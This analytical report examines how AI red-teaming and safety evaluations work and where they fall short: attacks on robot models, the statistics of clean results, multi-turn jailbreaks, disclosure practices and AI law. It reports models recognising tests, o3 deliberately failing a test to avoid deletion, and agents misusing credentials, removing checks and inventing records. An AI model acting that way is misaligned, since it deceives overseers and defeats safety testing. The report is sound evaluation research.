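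In simulation, the attack success rate ranged from 64.9% for the weakest model to 95.5% for the strongest. Failures that happen in a single moment, such as a collision, occurred in over 95% of runs, while failures that require one event to follow another occurred in 66.1%. The robot was still working on its task in most of the unsafe runs, so the failures did not come mainly from models that had stopped functioning.

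More capable models were generally easier to lead into unsafe actions. An improved version of one model completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks, up from 76.5%, but its attack success rate rose from 64.9% to 90.5%. The weaker model probably avoided some accidents because it failed to reach the dangerous object. A robot model's low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its success rate on ordinary tasks.

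These percentages don't measure how often a robot would cause an accident in a kitchen, since people rarely leave a knife in the exact position a program chose as the most dangerous. But the danger doesn't require a malicious attacker, because someone could leave an object in a bad place by accident. Before any adjustment, the researchers' first placements caused unsafe behaviour in about 39% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers chose even those positions from places where the robot was likely to move, so ordinary clutter would probably cause fewer failures.

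The researchers also ran a small test on real hardware. Two of the models controlled Franka robot arms in three tasks, such as putting a cup on a bowl, and succeeded more than 90% of the time in ordinary conditions. When the researchers added a knife or other obstacles, the arms behaved unsafely in over 80% of runs, with ten runs per task. Nine failures in ten runs would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. The test is good evidence that the problem exists outside the simulator, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often it occurs.

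Finally, the researchers used their unsafe runs to train a monitor that stops the robot when it detects danger. On familiar tasks, the monitor reduced the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4%. On unfamiliar tasks, it reduced the rate from 98.3% to 46.7%, but also lowered the robot's success in ordinary conditions by ten percentage points. These tests used the same kind of attack that produced the training data. A stronger test would let attackers adapt to the monitor.

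### What simulation misses

Researchers have reason to look for dangerous failures in simulation first, because a real robot can injure someone or break itself, and the search may take hundreds of runs. RedVLA's program usually moved an object one centimetre at a time and reran the scene. With a real arm, a person would have to reset the table after every run and stay clear of hazards such as a knife.

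Testing in simulation is common even for attacks on the physical world. Li and colleagues list 14 attacks on robot vision that they class as physical, meaning that the attacks alter real-world signals such as road signs and not just pixels. The listed test environments include a driving simulator or game engine for five of these attacks, and real-world data for only four.

A simulator contains only what its designers put into it, so it may omit worn joints, dirty cameras, slippery objects or a child who runs into the room. This could make a robot look safer than it is. A simulator can also make a robot look more dangerous, for example if it leaves out the emergency stop and the limits on speed and force that a commercial robot would have. RedVLA's four categories of hazard are damage to objects, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the environment. None is specifically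 about injury to people, the hazard many readers would most want to know about.

Laboratory trials have a similar problem, since they use harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that researchers should have to show that results on a safe substitute predict results on related tasks. As an example of a minimum standard, it proposes that the substitute explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance. This is a lenient standard, since almost three-quarters could remain unexplained. For robots, researchers could repeat a random sample of simulated failures on real hardware, with soft or blunt objects in place of dangerous ones, and report how many recur.

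A developer's card for a robot model should therefore include some facts that a chatbot's card doesn't need, namely which robot the developer used, how many of the runs were on real hardware, and whether the emergency stop and speed limits were on. The choice of robot matters because the same model may be harmless in a small plastic arm but dangerous in an industrial one.

### Time, money and openness

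Laboratory trials answer the most important question about biological misuse, but they are far too slow for the current pace of releases. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, or roughly 22,600 hours of work in total. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, more than twice as long as SecureBio's 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the results appeared six months after the last session.

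*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes saving time by predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a full trial only as a spot check or when the prediction passes a set limit. This could work once researchers have trial results for many models. So far they have results for only a few, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, strong benchmark scores did not lead to much success in the laboratory. Developers could instead run trials continuously with the newest models, as Hong and colleagues did when they added GPT-5 partway through. The results would not arrive in time for each release, but they would show whether uplift was growing.

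The laboratory trial was also unusually open for work on such a sensitive subject. After an advisory board had considered the risks, Hong and colleagues published their analysis code, the number of people who succeeded at each task, and an account of what went wrong.

The table compares these tests with the text-based red-teaming in system cards. The entries on realism and cost are interpretations.

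| | Text-based red-teaming | Laboratory uplift trials | Robot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Staff, outside experts, crowds or automated attackers | Mostly beginners, sometimes experts | Usually none; programs generate the test cases |
| Control group | Rarely any | People with the internet but no AI, in the better trials | The same model on unaltered images or scenes |
| Realism | Can use the actual product, but usually stops at an answer or a computer action | Real equipment and manual work, with harmless materials and simplified tasks | Mostly pictures or simulation, with a few runs on real arms |
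| Cost | From a few hours of an expert's time to 700,000 GPU hours | High: about 22,600 hours of participants' time for Hong and colleagues, plus a laboratory | Low per run in simulation, much higher on hardware |
| Sample size | From one attempt per scenario to millions of messages | From 8 to 153 people | 129,792 evaluations in RedPhys; ten runs per task on *RedVLA*'s real arms |
| Timing | Mostly in the last weeks before release, with some tests afterwards | Often too slow for a single release | After release, in both of these studies |
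| What is published | Usually a short summary in a system card | Methods, counts and analysis code, in the largest trial | Methods and success rates for each model, with code |

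## What does it prove when a red team finds nothing?

Developers often cite clean results as evidence that a model is safe to release. Anthropic, for example, stated that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How much a clean result proves depends partly on whether the testers could have found a fault and whether the test resembled real use, both of which are hard to judge. It also depends on the number of attempts, and that effect can be calculated.

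### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of requests of some kind, and testers make *n* independent attempts, meaning that the outcome of one attempt reveals nothing about the outcome of the next. Each attempt has a probability of 1 − p of turning up nothing harmful. The probability that every attempt turns up nothing is therefore:

(1 − p)^n

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, a test that makes 520 attempts would miss the fault 59.4% of the time (0.999^520).

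The table shows the chance of a clean result for other combinations, as calculated by Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| True failure rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
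| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test with 520 attempts will almost certainly expose a fault that appears once in 100 requests, but will almost certainly miss one that appears once in 10,000.

In practice nobody knows the true rate, so testers have to work backwards from the clean result to the rates that are still plausible. By convention, they rule out any rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies:

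(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article on interpreting studies in which nothing went wrong. For 520 clean attempts, the rule gives a bound of 0.58%, and the exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100, the exact bound is 0.14%.

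These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be zero. But finding no harmful outputs in 520 attempts does not rule out a rate of 0.57%, which would mean 5,700 harmful answers a day if a model received a million requests a day of the kind tested.

### How far should a clean result change anyone's mind?

In a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, Kaur uses the same arithmetic to ask how far a clean result should move someone from thinking a model is risky towards thinking it is acceptable. Kaur says the mathematics is elementary, and anyone can check most of it with a calculator. The assumptions about real failure rates are less certain.

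The argument rests on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. For a clean result, the ratio is:

[(1 − risky rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

A clean result can be fairly strong evidence about a common harm but weak evidence about a rare one. In one of Kaur's examples, a risky model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts is then 0.77 times as likely from the risky model as from the acceptable one, which would lower a 50% probability that the model is risky to about 44%. If the failure rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.07 and the probability would fall to about 7%.

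At the 1% rate, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model is risky, 458 reduce them tenfold and 915 reduce them a hundredfold. A harm that is 100 times rarer needs about 100 times as many prompts. The reduction to demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should demand a hundredfold reduction.

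At some point the required number of prompts becomes impractical. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000 prompts and asks for the rarest harm on which a clean result could still halve the odds. The answer is approximately:

ln 2 ÷ (100,000 × 0.5) = 0.000014

This is about one failure in 72,000 requests. If a harm is rarer than that, no benchmark within the limit can halve the odds, however varied its prompts are. Nobody has measured well how often models help with weapons, so Kaur does not claim that such help is that rare. If it is, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in that area and base their claims on other evidence, possibly including uplift trials.

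The limit of 100,000 prompts is a judgement about budgets, and a developer that could run a million independent prompts could test for failure rates ten times lower. Gray Swan's competition in November 2026 collected an average of about 219,000 messages per model, although these were far from independent. The assumption that an acceptable model fails half as often as a risky one matters less, because comparing the risky model with one that never fails would only halve the number of prompts required.

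Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If a risky model fails on 1% of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong. But in that case a single failure is also evidence that the model is acceptable, because a risky model would produce about five failures on average and an acceptable one between two and three. Kaur acknowledges this, but the abstract could lead readers to think that a clean result outweighs evidence of danger. If a risky model fails on only 0.1% of prompts, a single failure does count against the model being tested, and it is 1.7 times as strong as a clean result. A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the output, a possibility that no number of clean attempts rules out.

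Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes even more prompts. If the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, a comparison using AdvBench has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts for each model. None of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined is that large.

### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

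The calculations above assume independent attempts, but red-teamers base each attempt on the model's last answer. If an expert sends 100 messages in such a campaign, Kaur counts them as one trial, since they all depend on the same person's ideas and may all fail for the same reason. If all 100 fail, treating them as independent attempts would put the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attempt succeeds at about 3%. Counted correctly as one trial, the failed campaign leaves a 95% upper bound of 95% on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed.

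A search counts as a second trial only if a different person, or a program with a new random starting point, starts over without seeing the first one's notes. Thirty jailbreak specialists who share ideas in a group chat may therefore amount to little more than one trial. OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours on GPT-5.6 could have been one long search or thousands of separate ones.

A campaign is only one trial, but it can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts if it separates risky models from acceptable ones. This depends on how likely it is to find harm in a risky model and how likely it is to find harm in an acceptable one. The table shows how much a clean result should change the view of someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is risky. Kaur invented the rates in the first four rows as illustrations. The last row is a further illustration, and the last column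 applies Kaur's formula to each row.

| Test | Chance of finding harm in a risky model | Chance of finding harm in an acceptable model | Trials | Probability that the model is risky after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 520 | 44% |
| Campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| The same campaign, repeated | 90% | 10% | 5 | Under 0.01% |
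| Campaign that breaks almost any model | 90% | 85% | 5 | 12% |
| Weak campaign | 5% | 1% | 1 | 49% |

The three campaigns in the middle rows have the same 90% success rate against risky models, but one clean run of the first is stronger evidence of safety than five clean runs of the last. If a campaign's scoring rule is so loose that it counts harmless answers as harmful, the campaign might break almost any model, and when it finds nothing, that is mostly luck. Kaur therefore considers the attack success rate the wrong measure of a test's value. A clean result from a weak campaign also shows almost nothing, because its testers rarely find anything even in a dangerous model.

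To learn how often a red team would catch a risky model, a developer needs a positive control, which is a model with a known fault. The faulty variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused only 2.1% of requests in SecureBio's DNA screening test could serve as one. If nine out of ten other teams found the fault without being told about it, their failure to find such a fault in the next model would be fairly convincing evidence that it wasn't there. Kaur writes that developers routinely build models with known faults but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

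It is harder to estimate how often a campaign would find harm in an acceptable model, because the developer first needs a model it can be confident is acceptable. Kaur suggests cautiously using the highest plausible figure, which makes the clean result weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

A positive control also helps only if the known fault is about as hard to find as the unknown ones. Redwood Research questions whether this condition is met, in a post on claims that an assessment would have caught a serious problem. Anthropic relied on such a claim when it concluded, with moderate confidence, that Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make misaligned behaviour more likely. METR's Frontier Risk Report relies on similar claims. Redwood argues that these claims get no strong support from current ability tests or from auditing games, in which one team trains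 a flaw into a model and another tries to find it.

### Four prompts out of 328

Even exact counts can be ambiguous, as Kaur shows with the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, published in July 2023. Anthropic reported testing the model on 328 prompts it had kept out of training. For four of them, it judged a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%).

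But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24% (one harmful response to each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (five to each). Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment because users receive responses, not prompts. That is right for someone who asks once, but the rate per prompt is arguably a more useful measure of the risk from an attacker who can repeat a question five times. A developer could easily publish both.

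A related problem is that test authors often write many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The upper bound after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

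Kaur looked for this information in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result came with exact numbers of both failures and attempts, and none came with the information needed to correct for similar prompts. Kaur calls this review preliminary and leaves the full audit to a separate work, so the paper does not show how Kaur judged each document. The review also covers none of the 2026 system cards.

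As a remedy, Kaur offers a reporting template with 22 fields, to be completed for each model and each kind of harm. These are the most important ones for interpreting a clean result:

- what counts as one trial
- the exact number of trials and failures
- the number of responses sampled per prompt
- the upper bound on the failure rate
- how often the same test finds harm in a positive control and in an acceptable model
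- the strongest claim that the result supports

Kaur says developers already have the data for every field in the template. That is probably true of the counts, but Kaur admits that the figure for acceptable models is hard to estimate. The template has no field for who the testers were or which safeguards were on, so it would supplement the eight facts rather than replace them.

### Do test prompts resemble real requests?

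The rule of three applies only to requests like those in the test. If real users ask for different things or in different ways, the model's failure rate could be much higher than the bound.

Kaur compared the public benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. One method compared the words in the prompts, and the other used a language model to compare their meanings. By both methods, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests.

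This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, as expected for lists of harmful requests, but it doesn't show that they differ from real attacks, because the collection contains mostly ordinary conversations. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack attempts and argues that building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. On two further measures of distance, the benchmarks differed from each other about as much as from ordinary traffic. A clean result on one may therefore be weak evidence of a clean result on the other, even though both are meant to test for harmful requests.

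A model can also learn to refuse a particular wording but still help with the same harm when the request is worded differently. Kaur recommends testing reworded versions of each request, as well as kinds of attack that the developer has not trained against, and reporting the results separately. If the model resists familiar attacks much better than new ones, the red team probably found nothing because the model had learned to resist the kinds of attack used in the test.

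### Whole conversations instead of single prompts

Most public benchmarks send one prompt and score one answer, but an attacker can keep talking. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends testing whole conversations. In a passage Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company explains that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. The company also acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built.

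Business Standard describes a method in which one AI model plays the user and reacts to the answers of the model under test, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate. The method can catch cases where every question looks harmless but the whole conversation reveals a plan for fraud.

Counting whole conversations instead of single replies also raises the reported failure rate. If a model failed on 1% of replies and the replies were independent, it would fail at least once in 9.6% of ten-reply conversations. That figure could be higher if testers gradually increase the pressure during a conversation, since later replies would then be more likely to fail.

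In separate guidance, Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and advises developers to check them against real use. Simulated users may be more polite, less patient or less inventive than real attackers. The November recommendations draw on Anthropic's experience, not on an experiment that measured how much difference longer conversations make.

The technology company Cisco tested 15 models from five developers in *Proprietary Problems* (2026), using 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations. The figures below are from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

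| Model | Attack success rate, single prompt | Attack success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on single prompts but clearly less safe in conversation. Turning on Grok's reasoning reduced the success rate of conversational attacks against it from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of variation.

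Nova Micro's result suggests that the tests differed in more than conversation length. An attacker with several messages can always send the best single prompt first, so extra messages should not make a model harder to break. The two tests probably used different attacks, which may explain part of the difference in every row. Cisco also averaged only about 97 conversations per model, too few to draw conclusions from small differences. It sells security products, and the models it tested are older than the November 2026 flagships. Still, a rise from 2.7% to 24.7% is hard to dismiss, and it shows how misleading a good result on single prompts can be.

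A red team may also find nothing because the grader missed harmful answers. Many developers use AI models to grade answers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these graders can overlook harmful information or rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, a clean result on 520 prompts leaves an upper bound of about 1.15% on the rate of harmful answers, twice the bound for a grader that misses none. Anthropic recommends that developers check graders against human experts, which would provide the miss rate needed for this correction.

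A refusal isn't always safe. Ryan quotes Anthropic's example of a person in a mental health crisis, whom a model fails by refusing to engage. A model that always refuses to engage with such people could still get a clean result on a test that counts every refusal as a success.

### Models that recognise a test

More prompts or longer conversations may not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If a model avoids harmful behaviour whenever it detects a test, a developer could run 100,000 prompts and get 100,000 good answers, all for the same reason. Kaur points out that the prompts would no longer be independent, and that together they could reveal no more than the model's single decision to behave well. A positive control would not solve the problem unless the control model recognised tests equally often.

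Models can recognise a test without saying so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Searching a model's answers for comments about being tested would therefore miss most cases. The institute has since analysed separately whether models can distinguish a test from real use and whether they tend to do so (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

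For the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal signals to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. It found evidence of this in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the results make the model look too safe or too dangerous.

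Anthropic warns that a model may act more cautiously in a test than in real use, which would lead developers to overestimate its safety. O'Brien describes an extreme example from 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that models with high scores on a chemistry test would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score. A red team testing for dangerous abilities could find nothing because the model did the same.

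OpenAI has also found the opposite. *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models even though the rates were wrong. OpenAI calls the finding somewhat surprising. It concerns one kind of behaviour and may not hold for others.

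O'Brien considers a model's recognition that it is being tested less central to security tests, which focus more on whether an attack works than on how the model presents itself. For example, a separate filter that blocks dangerous text probably works the same way whoever is asking. Recognition is a more serious problem when testers want to know what a model can do, or what it would do without supervision.

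### Finding faults or certifying safety?

Many red-teamers would answer that these objections apply the wrong standard, because they are trying to find faults, not estimate how often they occur. Anthropic explained in August 2025 that some of its tests look for the most concerning actions a model might attempt, regardless of how likely the situation is in the real world or how likely the action is to succeed. An unrepresentative test is an advantage for this purpose. A tester who suspects a weakness should attack it repeatedly, even though this ruins any estimate of the average failure rate.

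OpenAI gives its auditing agents a large amount of computing power to change a model's tasks and surroundings, observe what it does and adapt. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. Each of these findings is useful however rare the behaviour is and however little a clean result would have proved. OpenAI turns some of them into fixed tests for later models.

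This is a good defence of red-teaming, but it doesn't justify treating a clean result as evidence of safety. If a developer says its testers were only looking for faults, it cannot also cite their failure to find any as a reason to release the model, unless it shows that they would probably have found a fault if there were one. Developers have often not shown this. A June 2025 forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found that companies usually did not explain why their results on dangerous abilities indicated safety, even when the models had scored highly. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations like any other scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support.

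A developer could follow this advice in a sentence or two. It could report, for example, that 520 independent prompts about fraud produced no harmful answers with all safeguards on, and that a failure rate of up to 0.57% on similar prompts remains plausible. For an expert campaign, it could report that three teams worked separately and found nothing, and that the same teams had found a known fault in eight of ten earlier trials. Both statements are less reassuring than "no harmful outputs found", but a reader could use them to judge the risk.

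The distinction will matter more if OpenAI carries out its plan to make its auditing agents a core source of evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The agents' failure to find a fault would then become part of the argument for release, so OpenAI would need to show how often they find known faults.

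## What happens to the findings, and what do laws and other industries require?

When a red team finds a fault, the developer usually decides alone whether to fix it and whether to tell anyone. The most systematic attempt to learn what developers do is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on November 18, 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They then looked for public evidence that companies or governments had acted on those findings.

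### From 1,120 findings to 154

Only 211 of the 1,120 findings counted as adverse, meaning faults that a company could be expected to fix. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Companies can hardly object to the choice of hazards, since it follows those frameworks. The researchers had also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

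Under the researchers' strict definition, a company response had to be a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and it had to be proportionate to the risk. The company also had to have documented the change publicly and explicitly attributed it. The researchers found such a response for 25 of the 179 significant findings and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

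In 2025, OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent within one business day after the US institute CAISI reported them. OpenAI then publicly described the episode and credited CAISI.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a warning that got no visible response beyond an automated reply. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several severely harmful answers, one of them about a chemical weapon. The Belfer figures come from published reports, so they don't cover private warnings like this one.

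The main weakness of the 86% figure is that a company may fix a fault without saying so. Crediting the tester draws attention to the failure, and describing the repair may help the next attacker. For example, OpenAI supplied a repaired variant within days of SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, which came too late for the study. But the remark about jailbreak resistance in OpenAI's system card did not name SecureBio, so a researcher who required explicit attribution might have recorded no response.

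Even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 faults, 77 of the 179 significant findings (43%) would still have had no adequate response. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the faults was quietly fixed, so the study is weak evidence about how many remain open. It strongly suggests that outsiders usually can't find out.

Deciding whether a response was "proportionate" takes judgement, and another team might have accepted some responses that this one rejected. Findings from the summer of 2026 had little time to draw a response before the study came out. Casper was not neutral on the question, since he has co-written several proposals for more outside scrutiny of AI companies. However, the sources are public, so other researchers can check them.

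Governments acted on few of the findings. The Belfer Center study documents some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

A government test that became public on the same day as the Belfer study drew replies from every company involved but no confirmed fix. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or took other protective steps, including suspending accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, and judged the resulting plans largely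 viable. They had also used outside sources and their own experience to develop the plans.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all sent written responses about their work to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT had refused many requests and asked where the details in the plans had come from. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the chatbots. GAO left the chatbots unnamed in its detailed findings and withheld the prompts, which is sensible for security but prevents the public from matching a particular failure to a later fix.

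### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Institutes and contracted testers have a contact at the company. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a review of seven companies' policies, points out that uninvited researchers often have none and that companies can restrict the accounts they need. Trying to produce harmful output usually breaks the terms of use. Companies that promise not to pursue people who report security faults often exclude jailbreaks from that promise, so researchers cannot be sure it protects them.

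In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then judges the submission by criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms bar participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

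A nondisclosure agreement with no end date keeps a jailbreak secret even after the company has fixed the flaw, when publishing it would do much less harm. It can also delay fixes at other companies, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models and it is unclear whether a researcher who has reported one to OpenAI may then warn Google.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes, where they have them. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and are a poor fit for such programmes. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but could not describe a method of attack or track what happened to a report. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can use a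 few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

Even well-connected testers have limited influence. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the non-profit that found Gemini's weakness on manipulation and that tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, companies listen but dispute how severe a fault is, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee they will act. Gleave's organisation could benefit if companies paid more attention to outside testers, and Barton-Cooper is describing a system in which he was ignored. But the companies' published terms support much of both men's complaint.

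Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from answering reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could later help someone prove a developer negligent. A company that has acknowledged a report can't easily claim it didn't know about the risk. Companies may also fail to answer because their safety teams are overworked.

Government pressure seems to have changed one company's practice quickly. In 2026 the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. Anthropic then opened an unpaid channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with no non-disclosure agreement required. Researchers can tell other affected companies and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed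 with companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It kept its older, stricter confidentiality terms for jailbreaks related to weapons, where a successful attack could do at least as much damage.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports all year, publish its criteria for severity and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fault is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert if they thought the company had graded a fault too low. In the longer term, they want an independent clearing house to collect reports, grade them on one scale, warn all affected companies at the same time and publish how long each model's faults took to fix. Publishing those times would fill much of the gap the Belfer researchers found.

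Cybersecurity has had a body of this kind since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute. It receives reports of software faults, coordinates repairs among the affected companies and then publishes an advisory. No single company can suppress a report indefinitely. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The paper also argues that policy debates focus too much on pre-release testing by staff and contractors, and overlook uninvited researchers, who are more numerous and can react quickly to new problems. The tool still depends on developers being willing to respond to the reports.

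### What the laws require

A law could require a developer to test its models, use outside testers, publish the results or fix the faults. These duties are easy to confuse, but a law that imposes one may not impose the others.

| Duty | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Illinois' SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Yes, including adversarial testing | Developers write their own framework and must follow it | Developers must publish a framework | Pledge to monitor abilities and behaviour |
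| Use outsiders | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | Developers must describe how they use them | The same, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Publish | Full report to the regulator, public summary where necessary | Framework, and a summary of risk assessments for new models | Framework | No legal duty |
| Fix | Must mitigate systemic risks; the Commission can demand measures | Must apply the measures in their own framework | Not part of the audit duty | No legal duty |

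The EU's rules are the most direct. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how they can do this, and signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

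The Code, as quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A developer can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, this exception could matter a good deal.

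Signatories send the European AI Office a full model report, but they have to publish a summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand that a developer mitigate a serious risk or withdraw the model.

California's SB 53 mostly holds developers to commitments they write themselves. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns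 allow.

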